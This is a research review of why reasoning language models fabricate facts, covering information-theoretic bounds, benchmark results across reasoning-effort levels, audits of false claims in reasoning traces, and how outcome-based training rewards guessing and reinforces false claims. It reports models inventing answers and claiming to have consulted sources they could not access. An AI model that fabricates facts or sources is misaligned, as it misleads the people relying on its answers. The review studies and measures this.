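The flat accuracy has a partial explanation in information theory. It applies to what Zhao and colleagues, following Kalai and his co-authors, call arbitrary facts: facts that nothing else predicts, such as a stranger's birthday. Suppose a prompt *c* has *m* possible answers, all equally likely, and *A* is the correct one. Training produces a model *p̂*, which may or may not have stored something about *A*. At test time the model generates a transcript *T*, and the final output *R̂* is computed from that transcript. The four form a chain:

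A → p̂ → T → R̂

Each stage depends on the earlier ones only through the stage just before it. The true answer can influence the weights during training, but after training, everything in the transcript comes from the weights and the prompt.

The mutual information between *A* and another quantity is the amount by which knowing that quantity reduces uncertainty about *A*, measured here in bits. By a standard result called the data-processing inequality, it can't increase along such a chain:

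I(A; R̂ | c) ≤ I(A; T | c) ≤ I(A; p̂ | c)

The output therefore carries no more information about the true answer than the trained model does, however long the transcript is. The same limit applies to voting over many runs and to methods that read the model's token probabilities.

Fano's inequality turns this ceiling on information into a floor on errors. Before anyone sees the output, the uncertainty about *A* is log *m*. Afterwards, what remains is at most log 2, for whether the output is right, plus log *m* in the cases where it is wrong and any answer might be the true one. Rearranging gives:

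Pr(R̂ ≠ A | c) ≥ 1 − [I(A; p̂ | c) + log 2] / log m

With 1,000 equally likely answers, log₂ *m* is about 9.97 bits and log₂ 2 is 1 bit. If the model has stored nothing about the fact, the error probability is at least 1 − 1/9.97, or about 90%. If it has stored half the needed information, about 4.98 bits, the lower bound is 1 − 5.98/9.97, or about 40%.

Actual error rates can be much higher than these floors. A model with no information would have to guess, and would be wrong 99.9% of the time. With half the information, the error rate depends on how that information is spread across the questions. A model that knew half of such facts perfectly and nothing about the rest would be wrong about 50% of the time. One that could narrow every question down to 32 candidates would have almost the same amount of information on average but would be wrong 97% of the time.

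This error probability counts an abstention as an error, so it isn't a floor on fabrication. A model that always said "I don't know" would satisfy the inequality without inventing anything. For wrong answers alone, the corresponding result is:

Pr(wrong answer | c) ≥ answer rate − [I(A; p̂ | c) + log 2] / log m

In the example with no stored information, the last term is about 10%. A model that answers 30% of such questions must therefore give wrong answers to at least 20% of all the questions, and one that answers 80% must give wrong answers to at least 70%. If longer reasoning raises the answer rate on facts the model never learned, the minimum rate of fabrication rises too. The mathematics doesn't imply that longer reasoning will raise the answer rate. That increase has been observed in particular models, and Zhao and colleagues leave its cause open.

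The argument also doesn't explain by itself why accuracy stopped rising. The ceiling is the same at every effort level, and a model could be well below it. GPT-5 evidently was well below it at minimal effort, because switching to low effort doubled its SimpleQA accuracy. The flat results above low effort suggest that a short trace recovers most of what these models can recall by reasoning. This finding is empirical and could change with a model trained to search its memory better.

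### Questions limited by information or by computation

Many questions involve more than arbitrary facts. Zhao and colleagues call a question information-limited if the model lacks the facts it needs, and compute-limited if the facts are available but the model hasn't done enough computation with them. More reasoning can help only with compute-limited questions.

One compute-limited question from FRAMES asks who would have been the British prime minister when Princess Diana was ten, had she been born three years earlier. With a budget of 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro got as far as moving her birth to 1958, then answered Harold Macmillan. With 512 tokens, it also worked out that she would have turned ten in 1968, and correctly named Harold Wilson. It presumably already knew who was prime minister that year. Across FRAMES, 71.5% of the model's errors that disappeared with this doubling of the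 budget became correct answers, a very different pattern from Grok-3 mini's on SimpleQA.

Small budgets can also make a model look more cautious than it is, and part of Gemini 2.5 Flash's rise in fabrication came from giving it enough tokens to finish. When asked the amount of the bond on which Jeffrey Epstein left jail in 2006, it used up its 256 tokens while still planning how to find the answer, and abstained. With 512 tokens, it said that several news sources agreed, though it couldn't consult any of them, and answered $2 million. The reference answer is $3,000.

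BrowseComp-Plus, a test of hard-to-find facts, gives the clearest contrast between the two kinds of question. One typical question asks for a film based on several indirect clues, such as that an article's author shares a name with the winner of an architecture medal. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 200 of these questions with and without a search tool. With search, more reasoning effort raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised wrong answers by over 10 percentage points.

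Even with search, the model answered slightly more often at higher effort, with its answer rate rising from about 58% to 61%. But its error rate among attempts fell from 29% to 13%, so it gave fewer wrong answers overall. With search, the transcript depends on an outside source as well as the model, and that source can supply information the weights lack. However, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of longer thinking from that of additional searching, because higher effort can produce both.

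A search tool also helps only if the model uses it. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested this with agents that had tools for finding the evidence they needed. On 380 tasks from one benchmark, GPT-5.4 skipped the tools on 32% of tasks with reasoning off and 3% at high effort, and its accuracy rose from 8% to 45%. GPT-5.5 still skipped them on 87% of the same tasks at high effort, with no clear gain in accuracy.

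### Do newer models behave the same way?

The experiments by Zhao and colleagues cover only short answers, and nearly all the models date from 2025. The prompts also affect the results. The team asked every model except GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 to answer only when sure, which leads to abstentions that longer reasoning can turn into errors. They told Claude instead to use its whole thinking budget. When they removed the request to answer only when sure for several other models, hallucination ratios exceeded 90% for Qwen3-8B and 70% for o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and longer reasoning still didn't consistently lower them.

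AA-Omniscience, a benchmark by Jackson and colleagues whose prompt also invites abstention, offers a larger check. By March 2026, its results included 11 models tested at two or more levels of reasoning. Multiplying each model's Omniscience hallucination rate by the share of questions it didn't get right gives its wrong answers as a share of all questions. This share was higher at the highest reasoning level than at the lowest for ten of the 11 models, excluding the minimal setting of GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, at which they hardly reason. From minimal to high effort, the share fell from 62% to 49% for GPT-5 and from 72% to 41% for GPT-5 mini, so going from almost no reasoning to some had the opposite effect from adding more. The table shows six of the models, without the minimal setting.

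| Model and effort | Right | Wrong | Error rate among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low to high | 37% → 41% | 47% → 49% | 56% → 55% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium to high | 22% → 24% | 33% → 41% | 60% → 63% |
| GPT-5.2, medium to extra high | 38% → 44% | 38% → 45% | 50% → 51% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low to high | 14% → 16% | 74% → 79% | 84% → 84% |
| gpt-oss-120b, low to high | 16% → 22% | 66% → 72% | 81% → 77% |
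| Gemini 3 Pro, low to high | 47% → 56% | 45% → 40% | 49% → 42% |

The last column, which leaves out partly correct answers, barely changes for most of these models but falls considerably for two. GPT-5.2 gave about 6 more right answers per hundred questions and 7 more wrong ones, so its additional answers were nearly as accurate as the rest. Longer reasoning made these models answer more often, but it didn't make each answer much less reliable. Gemini 3 Pro is the only one of the 11 that gave fewer wrong answers at high effort. It already answered 92% of the questions at low effort, so it had few abstentions left to turn into answers. Its Omniscience rate still rose from 85% to 91%, and a reader who looked only at that rate would have concluded that it fabricated more.

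A much larger experiment gives the opposite result for one of the models in the table. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, tested gpt-oss-120b at three effort levels on about 150,000 obscure facts from Arabic Wikipedia. On the questions in Arabic, accuracy rose from 17.9% at low effort to 23.8% at high effort, and wrong answers fell from 80.8% to 73.6%. They say this is the same direction Zhao and colleagues found, but their own figures show errors falling.

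At high effort, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy rose by about six points on both tests, but its abstentions differed. On AA-Omniscience, the share of responses that were neither right nor wrong fell from 18% at low effort to 7% at high effort. On the Arabic facts, it abstained only 1.3% of the time at low effort, so nearly all of its accuracy gain came from replacing wrong answers with right ones. The true gain on the Arabic facts may be smaller, because 48.9% of the high-effort samples ran out of tokens while reasoning, and facts with too many such samples were dropped from the comparison. Still, the same model can fabricate more or less often at high effort depending on how often it abstains at low effort.

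Aijaz and colleagues also found that gpt-oss-120b, at its default setting, spent an average of 412 reasoning tokens on questions about Arabic facts when it lacked the answer and 210 when it had it. Long traces would therefore contain more errors even if length had no effect, so studies that simply compare long traces with short ones can mislead. Only experiments that change the reasoning effort on the same questions avoid this problem.

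There is less evidence on the newest models, because the leading published scores tend to come from the top two effort settings. On Jackson and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at extra high. On the newer version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis reported an accuracy of 67% for Claude Fable 5.1 at extra high effort and 68% at maximum. Accuracy appears to level off at the highest settings for these models too, but these figures can't show what happens between low and high effort.

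Other recent tests had mixed results. *DeclineCraft* (2026) found that, across 13 models without retrieval, turning thinking on lowered the rate at which they correctly declined to answer by an average of 14 points. In *PhantomBench*, however, gpt-oss-20b invented fewer details at medium reasoning effort than at low. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4 mini would notice that a reported bug didn't exist and leave the code alone. It did so 61.5% of the time at low effort and 65.8% at extra high, a difference well within the margin of error. In *HalluWorld*, which uses artificial worlds that don't require recall, GPT-5.5's hallucination rate was 4.8% both with reasoning off and at high effort.

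Fixing the number of answers is one way to take abstention out of the comparison. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) gave GPT-5.5 the title, abstract and publication details of 1,000 papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each, without search. They ran every request at low and high effort and looked for the references in four bibliographic databases. The share they could verify rose from 78.3% at low effort to 84.8% at high effort, and the share with no acceptable match fell from 12.4% to 6.8%. Verification improved in every field they compared, by 1.8 to 12.0 percentage points.

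Longer reasoning thus reduced apparent fabrication in a recent model that was working from memory and had to give a fixed number of answers. The task probably made this easier than SimpleQA would, because a model asked for 20 relevant papers can replace a doubtful one with a better-known work, while a model asked for one particular date has no such alternative if it doesn't know the answer. Mobini and colleagues checked whether the references existed, but not whether the high-effort lists were also more useful.

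## How facts recalled in the reasoning help or mislead the answer

A model can't reason its way to a fact it never learned, but it also fails to recall many facts it did learn. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that writing a reasoning trace helps the model recall facts it learned, for two reasons. The extra tokens give it more computation before it answers, and writing down related facts makes the answer easier to recall. But some of what the model writes down is false, and traces that contain false statements lead to correct answers less often.

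### Reasoning on and off

Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off. They used the questions in SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a test made by filling templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?" with different names. Each model answered each question up to 100 times in each mode.

The main measure was pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* answers is right. If *c* of a model's *n* answers to a question are right, the estimate is:

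pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. A model that is right in 2 of 100 attempts has a pass@1 of 2%, a pass@10 of 19% and a pass@50 of 75%. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@k at high *k* shows whether the model can produce the right answer at all.

Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both tests, often by more at higher *k*. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, it nearly doubled the score at some values of *k*. Breaking complex questions into steps doesn't seem to explain these gains, because most SimpleQA Verified questions need only one step, and those that need more showed no clearly larger gain.

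A higher pass@k doesn't mean fewer fabrications, because the measure ignores wrong answers and a model could raise its score by guessing more widely. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, give good evidence that wider guessing isn't the main cause of higher scores. They count a fact as encoded if a model can reproduce it, without thinking, when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. A model may have encoded that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail to answer which band played its first gig there.

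GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the 2,150 facts tested, but without thinking they couldn't reliably recall 26–34% of them. In models built for thinking, turning thinking on recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts they couldn't recall directly, compared with 5–20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. The models' answers also became more consistent across attempts, whereas wider guessing would have made them more varied. So reasoning seems mainly to help models recall facts they have stored.

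### Filler text in place of reasoning

A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. Each token in a reasoning trace therefore adds computation, and later tokens can use the results. This means a trace might help the model answer even if its words meant nothing.

To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced each of Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again. The table compares the model's accuracy with and without filler. The figures for full reasoning leave out a few questions, so they are only roughly comparable.

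| Gemini 2.5 Flash | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Repeated filler | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Full reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

Most of the gain in ordinary accuracy didn't depend on the content of the reasoning trace. In reasoning mode, repeating "Let me think." helped consistently more than using it once, so the length of the filler mattered as well as the mode. For example, when asked when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model answered 2019 with reasoning off, and correctly answered 2018 with either full reasoning or long filler. Its original trace did little more than restate the question and plan a web search.

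On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit of filler grew until the input reached about 2,048 tokens, then declined at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. No amount of filler matched real reasoning on pass@k, so the content of the trace must matter too.

*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports similar gains in several open-weight models on other kinds of tasks. When Kimi K2.5 counted to fill space instead of reasoning in words, its accuracy on systems of equations rose from 28.7% to 45.8%. Filler placed before the question didn't help. This fits the computational explanation, because a model can't work on a question it hasn't read yet.

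### How related facts help

Gekhman and colleagues then kept only the facts in each trace. A language model listed the concrete factual statements and removed any that only repeated the question. It also removed statements that gave away the correct answer or the answer Gemini 2.5 Flash had chosen. Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered the question again using this list.

With reasoning off, the list of recalled facts helped considerably more than meaningless text of similar length. It helped even more when it replaced the reasoning trace in reasoning mode. On EntityQuestions, this replacement matched full reasoning with far less computation.

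One question was "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?" With reasoning off, the model wrongly answered Jitari Malla. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers then removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king and gave the model the remaining facts with reasoning off, and it again answered correctly. When given filler of the same length instead of these facts, it named the seventh king. The list had changed the question from who was tenth to who came next, which is much closer to how a text about Nepal would present the information.

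The filter removed only statements that linked the answer to the question, so the correct answer could still appear elsewhere in a list. When a stricter filter removed every fact that mentioned the correct answer, the benefit shrank but remained well above that of filler, so seeing the answer can explain only part of the benefit.

Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, found that a model's recalled facts can also help a separate copy of the model. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B to write linking facts, then gave these facts to a copy without this training, along with retrieved material that was not enough to answer the question. Average accuracy on three tests rose from 24.4% to 31.3%. Each question needs several facts, so the benefit from linking facts is less surprising here than it is for one-step questions.

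Models may also recall less by default than they could. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that telling reasoning models to think step by step improved their recall of facts but not their performance on math.

### An audit of intermediate claims

Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check each factual claim separately in all 100 traces for each question. The model labelled each claim correct, incorrect, unknown or impossible to understand without more context. The researchers discarded traces that contained no claims or had any claim not labelled correct or incorrect. They classified a remaining trace as clean if all its claims were correct and contaminated if at least one was incorrect.

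On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of clean traces led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of contaminated ones. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

The checker had instructions to label a claim incorrect if it found no evidence either way, so some obscure true claims probably counted as false. The researchers checked ten "correct" and ten "incorrect" labels by hand and agreed with all of them, but ten is a small enough sample that up to about a quarter of all "incorrect" labels could still be wrong. The results also don't separate wrong answers from abstentions, so a contaminated trace that didn't lead to a right answer may have ended in an abstention rather than a fabrication.

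### Do false claims cause wrong answers?

Hard questions could produce both false claims and wrong answers, even if neither caused the other. To reduce this problem, Gekhman and colleagues compared clean and contaminated traces for the same question. They used only questions with at least ten traces of each kind and left out those where both kinds were always right or always wrong.

They plotted each question as a point, with the share of clean traces that led to a right answer on the horizontal axis and the same share for contaminated traces on the vertical axis. If false claims made no difference, the points should scatter around a diagonal line with a slope of 1. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 for SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions. If such a line passes through zero, then when 50% of a question's clean traces lead to a right answer, about 42% of its contaminated traces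 do.

A slope below 1 is weaker evidence than it seems, because ten traces give only a rough estimate of how often clean traces are right, and random error in the horizontal values flattens a fitted line. Even if false claims had no effect, an ordinary fitted line would have an expected slope of about 0.83 if every question had just ten clean traces and the true rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%. With 50 clean traces per question, the expected slope would be 0.96. Most questions probably had more than ten, so this error could explain much of the result but may not explain all of it.

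Most of the 15-point gap in the pooled figures seems to come from the difficulty of the questions. When the researchers simulated choosing among traces by verified facts, traces with only true claims were on average just over one percentage point more accurate than all traces with claims, on the same questions. The gap between traces with only true claims and traces with a false claim must be larger than that, because the wider group includes both. But unless traces with false claims were rare, it is still far below 15 points.

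Even on a single question, a model might settle on a wrong answer early and then write false claims to support it. The CV and membership list that gpt-oss-20b cited for John Mylopoulos's fellowship may be examples. The filter would have removed a statement of the fellowship date itself, but not every false claim supporting it.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, show that models can settle on an answer early in their reasoning. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict its final answer from part of its reasoning. On a multiple-choice test that relies mainly on recall, the probes could often predict the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b near the start, well before the text revealed them. On harder science questions, the probes' accuracy began near chance and improved gradually.

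*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) didn't reproduce the early predictions in a much smaller model. A quarter of the way through the trace, its probe was right 29.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for always choosing the most common letter. Scale may explain the difference, since Boppana and colleagues found that answers became predictable later in smaller models. In multiple-choice questions, the model also sees the right answer among the options, so it could settle on an answer sooner than it would on an open question.

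The recalled-facts experiment shows that the content of a trace affects the answer. If true facts can lead a model to the right name, false ones can presumably lead it to a wrong one. The audit is consistent with this but can't show how often it happens. A more direct test would change one true fact in a list to a false one and leave everything else the same.

### How false claims accumulate

A longer trace usually has room for more claims. If each claim is false with probability *e*, and errors are independent, the chance that a trace with *n* claims contains at least one false claim is:

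1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If 5% of claims are false and errors are independent, the chance that at least one claim is false is 23% for 5 claims, 64% for 20 and 92% for 50. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, trace a similar argument about tokens to Yann LeCun, who made it in 2023. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a text of 100 tokens would be entirely correct only 37% of the time.

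In experiments by Zhao, Hooi and Ng, accuracy stayed mostly flat as traces grew several times longer. If every false claim did as much harm as the pooled audit results suggest, the SimpleQA Verified figures imply that accuracy would fall from 38% with 5 claims to 28% with 50. Additional true facts may have offset some of the harm in the experiments, but the calculation more likely overstates it.

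Errors aren't independent, so the formula can be too low or, if errors cluster, too high. Suppose a model knows nothing about one topic in ten and gets half its claims wrong there, but makes no mistakes elsewhere. Its average error rate is still 5%, but only about 10% of its 20-claim traces contain a false claim, instead of the 64% given by the formula. Those traces contain ten false claims on average, so the harm is concentrated on a few questions.

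The formula underestimates the chance of a false claim if later claims are less reliable than early ones. With an error rate of 5% for the first 5 claims and 10% for the next 15, the chance of at least one false claim is 84%. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, found a decline of this kind in biographies by GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering. Precision fell from 94.5% in biographies of about 100 words to 90.5% in those of about 500.

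The researchers concluded that the model was running out of facts it knew well. Precision was 2 to 3 points higher when it wrote 200 words on each of two parts of a person's life than when it wrote 400 words on one part. Lengthening an earlier section on a different topic made almost no difference. Reasoning at length about one obscure date seems especially likely to exhaust what a model knows, though the experiment didn't test reasoning traces.

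Early errors had little effect on later ones in those biographies. A false statement was slightly more likely right after another false one, with a correlation of about 0.1, but there was no detectable effect on statements further on. When a correct first sentence was changed to a false one, the precision of the rest stayed at about 91%. But in the example given, the change only moved Harrison Ford's birth date by a year and a day, and few other facts about him depend on that.

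Errors can spread more easily when each step depends on the one before. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models made more mistakes in long tasks when their context already contained some, and did better when they saw only the most recent turns. Thinking removed the effect of earlier mistakes, according to the summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026).

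### Why a false claim may not reach the answer

A model can abandon a false claim in its reasoning, correct it, or never use it. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped which steps in a reasoning trace depended on which earlier ones. In mathematics and science problems, 79.6% of the reasoning models' erroneous steps had no connection to the final answer. Another 6.0% fed into an answer that was still right, and only 14.4% led to a wrong one.

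If the same proportion held for factual claims, a 50-claim trace would have about a 30% chance of containing an error that led to a wrong answer, compared with a 92% chance of containing any error. But the proportion could well be higher, because a made-up date may conflict with nothing else in the trace, whereas a mistake in algebra often produces a contradiction that the model can notice. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) found that models solving such problems usually recovered from false statements inserted into their traces, but they may recover less often from errors in factual claims.

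The position of an error also matters. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), final accuracy was on average 40% lower when the first reasoning step was wrong. Harder questions may again explain part of that gap, but it remained large among questions of similar difficulty.

When the facts are in a supplied document, a model can also recover from an unfaithful step by using something it remembers. In *GRACE* (2026), which tests reasoning over such documents, 49.5% of traces with at least one unfaithful step still reached the right answer. In some of these traces, the model corrected itself. In others, it ignored the document and relied on knowledge that happened to be right.

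True claims in the reasoning don't guarantee a true answer either. In the audit by Gekhman and colleagues, 58.6% of clean traces on SimpleQA Verified did not lead to the right answer. Their filter removed statements of the answer itself, so a trace could count as clean even if the model made up the answer at the end. A model can correctly recall a person's country, profession and employer and then invent the date the user asked for.

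## How training rewards shape fabricated reasoning

A reasoning trace can contain false claims and still lead to the right answer. An outcome reward scores only the final answer, so such a trace gets the same reward as one in which every claim is true, and training reinforces a lot of text that nobody has checked. Developers use outcome rewards because software can easily compare a short answer with a reference, while checking every statement in a long trace is slow and expensive.

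### What an outcome reward reinforces

Many developers train reasoning models with a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. With an outcome reward, it has four steps.

1. The model writes several attempts at the same question, for example eight.
2. A grader gives each attempt a reward R, typically 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it isn't.
3. The software compares each reward with the rest of the group to get an "advantage", A = (R − mean) / standard deviation.
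4. It adjusts the weights so that every token in an attempt with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and every token in an attempt with a negative advantage becomes less likely.

The size of the advantage depends on how many of the attempts succeed.

| Right attempts out of eight | Advantage of a right attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
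| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

Training assigns the same advantage to every token in an attempt, including those in false claims. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) illustrates this with a question whose answer is Mount Everest. In its reasoning trace, the model suggests that Everest is in Arizona and is 3,000 metres tall, then retracts both claims and answers correctly. Because the answer is correct, training makes the whole attempt more likely, including the sentence about Arizona.

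False claims also occur in failed attempts, where training makes them less likely. If a claim is equally common in right and wrong attempts, these changes should roughly cancel out. An outcome reward therefore has no general tendency to add or remove irrelevant false claims. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) shows formally that two models that give the same answers equally often earn the same expected reward, however different their traces are. However, a particular claim may appear in only one attempt, and training then makes it more or less likely depending on whether that attempt happened to succeed.

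Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, give three theoretical reasons why outcome rewards might lead to hallucination. First, learning is noisy when right answers are rare. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the variance of the update is (1 − p)/p times the square of its average, or 99 times when *p* is 1%. Second, a model can get stuck. If it always gives the same wrong answer, every reward is zero and training doesn't change it, as in the last row of the table. Third, they argue that a model must keep varying its outputs to find answers that earn a reward, which raises the risk of false ones.

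The first two reasons better explain why errors might survive training than why they would become more common. The argument about variety is less certain, because reinforcement learning can also make a model's outputs less varied. Atmakuru and Goyal included a control group in their experiment partly to account for that effect.

### Why guessing pays

An outcome reward of this kind also gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues show that abstaining is therefore never the best choice. A guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average, while abstaining scores zero. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than abstaining.

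The same thing happens within a GRPO group. Suppose the model attempts a question eight times, guessing right once, guessing wrong three times and abstaining four times. The right guess has an advantage of +2.65 and each of the other attempts has −0.38, so training discourages the honest abstentions exactly as much as the wrong guesses.

Training rewards could also encourage models to invent sources. If a model abstains on most attempts at a question, anything that leads it to answer will sometimes earn a reward, and inventing a source could have that effect. Before naming the year of John Mylopoulos's fellowship, gpt-oss-20b cited a membership list it had no way to consult. It may have done so because training had rewarded similar citations, although no experiment has traced that answer to its training.

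Kalai and colleagues propose taking off points for wrong answers, as AA-Omniscience does. The penalty is t/(1 − t) points, where *t* is a chosen confidence threshold, so the expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only when the model's chance of being right, *p*, is greater than the threshold, *t*. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. A model that is 60% sure would gain 0.2 points on average by answering at the 50% threshold, but lose 0.6 at the 75% threshold. AA-Omniscience's one-point penalty corresponds to the 50% threshold.

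They also want each question to state its threshold, so that a model can do well at every threshold by answering only when its confidence is high enough. Without a stated threshold, no single model is best, because a cautious model does better under some penalties and a bold model does better under others. Some exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have also taken off points for wrong answers.

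Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular AI benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scale could still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair response that contained made-up facts. Search tools don't remove the incentive to guess, because a model still gains by guessing whenever its search fails.

The argument shows which behavior a score favors, but not how strongly real models respond to the score. Developers can also use other rewards. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes one method, TruthRL, that distinguishes right answers, hallucinations and expressions of uncertainty, and reports that it significantly reduced hallucination rates. With such a reward, developers have to choose how heavily to penalize wrong answers. If the penalty is too high, the model will withhold many answers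 that would have been right.

The argument applies to reasoning of any length, since a model that answers at once has the same incentive to guess. Long reasoning may just give the model more chances to find an answer that seems good enough to guess. That could be why several models answered more questions at higher effort in the experiments by Zhao, Hooi and Ng.

### Comparing ways of training a reasoning model

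Reinforcement learning is often only one part of post-training. Another is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written examples, such as long reasoning traces from a stronger model. Developers can use either method alone, or fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared 12 reasoning models with related models that don't reason first. The table shows the range of accuracy changes in percentage points.

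| Training | Pairs of models | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
| Reinforcement only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| Fine-tuning only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

They conclude that models hallucinate less with both stages but more with only one. The pattern is fairly consistent, but there are only a few models of each kind, and they also differ in size and training data. The comparison models in the first row are mostly ones that had already learned to follow instructions, while those in the other two rows are base models, which haven't had post-training. Some of the gains are also tiny, and the smallest, 0.6 points on SimpleQA, could easily be chance.

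A more basic problem is that these figures measure only accuracy. Accuracy can fall because a model abstains more or never reaches an answer, and it can rise even as the model gives more false answers, as happened from o1 to o3 on PersonQA.

Yao and colleagues also looked for two kinds of failure in the wrong answers.

- **Flaw repetition:** the model keeps returning to the same faulty idea in different words. Asked for a line from the television series *House of the Dragon*, one model repeated an invented speech about fear until it ran out of space.
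- **Think-answer mismatch:** the final answer contradicts the trace. Asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers, a jazz group, one model settled on Freddie Keppard in its reasoning and then answered Fred Hager.

On SimpleQA, flaw repetition occurred in 17.8% of the wrong answers from a model trained only with reinforcement learning, 9.7% of those from a fine-tuned model and 5.6% of those from a model trained with both. Mismatches occurred in 4.6%, 1.0% and 1.0%, in the same order. Even for the model trained only with reinforcement learning, the two failures account for less than a quarter of the wrong answers. "Hallucination" is a misleading label for all of these failures because, in the case of the speech about fear, the model fabricated in its trace but never gave the user an answer.

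Their last experiment used probes to predict, from a model's internal activations, whether the model would answer correctly. A probe can do this only if the activations carry some information about the model's uncertainty. They report that this information became weaker in models with only one training stage. But nine of the ten published probe accuracies are identical to the models' accuracies on TriviaQA. One is 15.5%, for a model that answered 15.5% of the questions correctly. A classifier that always predicted that this model would answer incorrectly would have been right about 84% of the time. The table probably contains the wrong numbers, so it isn't evidence for or against the conclusion.

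The model whose weights had changed most from its base model became slightly more accurate, while models with much smaller changes became less accurate. Large changes to the weights therefore don't seem to explain the losses in accuracy by themselves.

Results for the same models differ on other tests. DeepSeek-R1, which had both training stages, beat DeepSeek-V3 by 4.7 points on SimpleQA. But Li and Ng found that it did worse on all three of their tests, and it also made more unsupported claims in long answers. On one of Li and Ng's tests, the model has to say which of two answers is correct, and accuracy fell from 70.6% for V3 to 51.8% for R1. That test may partly measure whether a model gives a usable answer. A small model distilled from R1 scored 11.6%, although guessing would give about 50%, so it probably often failed to give one.

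### Do models memorize their own false claims?

Atmakuru and Goyal directly tested whether models learn false claims from rewarded traces. They trained six open models with GRPO on 3,609 questions, either from TriviaQA or from QuALITY, a set of questions about stories and articles. For QuALITY, they first trained the models on the stories and then asked the questions without showing the text.

For each training question with both right and wrong attempts, the researchers picked a right attempt at random. GPT-4.1-mini then found a false claim in that attempt's reasoning trace, checking it against the original story or a web search. It turned the claim into a multiple-choice question, with the false claim and three other plausible answers as the options. For example, the claim that Mount Everest is in Arizona would become a question about where Mount Everest is.

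The researchers put these questions to copies of the model saved at different points in training. Their memorization score for a false claim *h* is:

m(h) = average recall of h after the update − recall of h just before it

Recall is 1 if the model chooses the false claim and 0 if it doesn't. If a model didn't choose the claim before the update but chose it in three of the next six saved copies, the score is 0.5. For comparison, the researchers collected false claims from traces on questions that the models never trained on.

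Recall of the rewarded claims rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 points for the other claims. The difference appeared in all six models and on both sets of questions, and the models still remembered the claims after a second pass through the training data. While the models were learning false claims from their own reasoning, their accuracy on new questions rose by 8.93 points on QuALITY and 3.22 on TriviaQA.

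Retracting a claim hardly changed its score. On TriviaQA, claims that the model had retracted averaged about 3.8 points, compared with 3.9 for those it hadn't. This makes sense because GRPO reinforces the false sentence as well as the correction. The effect was generally stronger on harder questions. When only one attempt in eight is right, that attempt has a large advantage, so any false claims in it are strongly reinforced.

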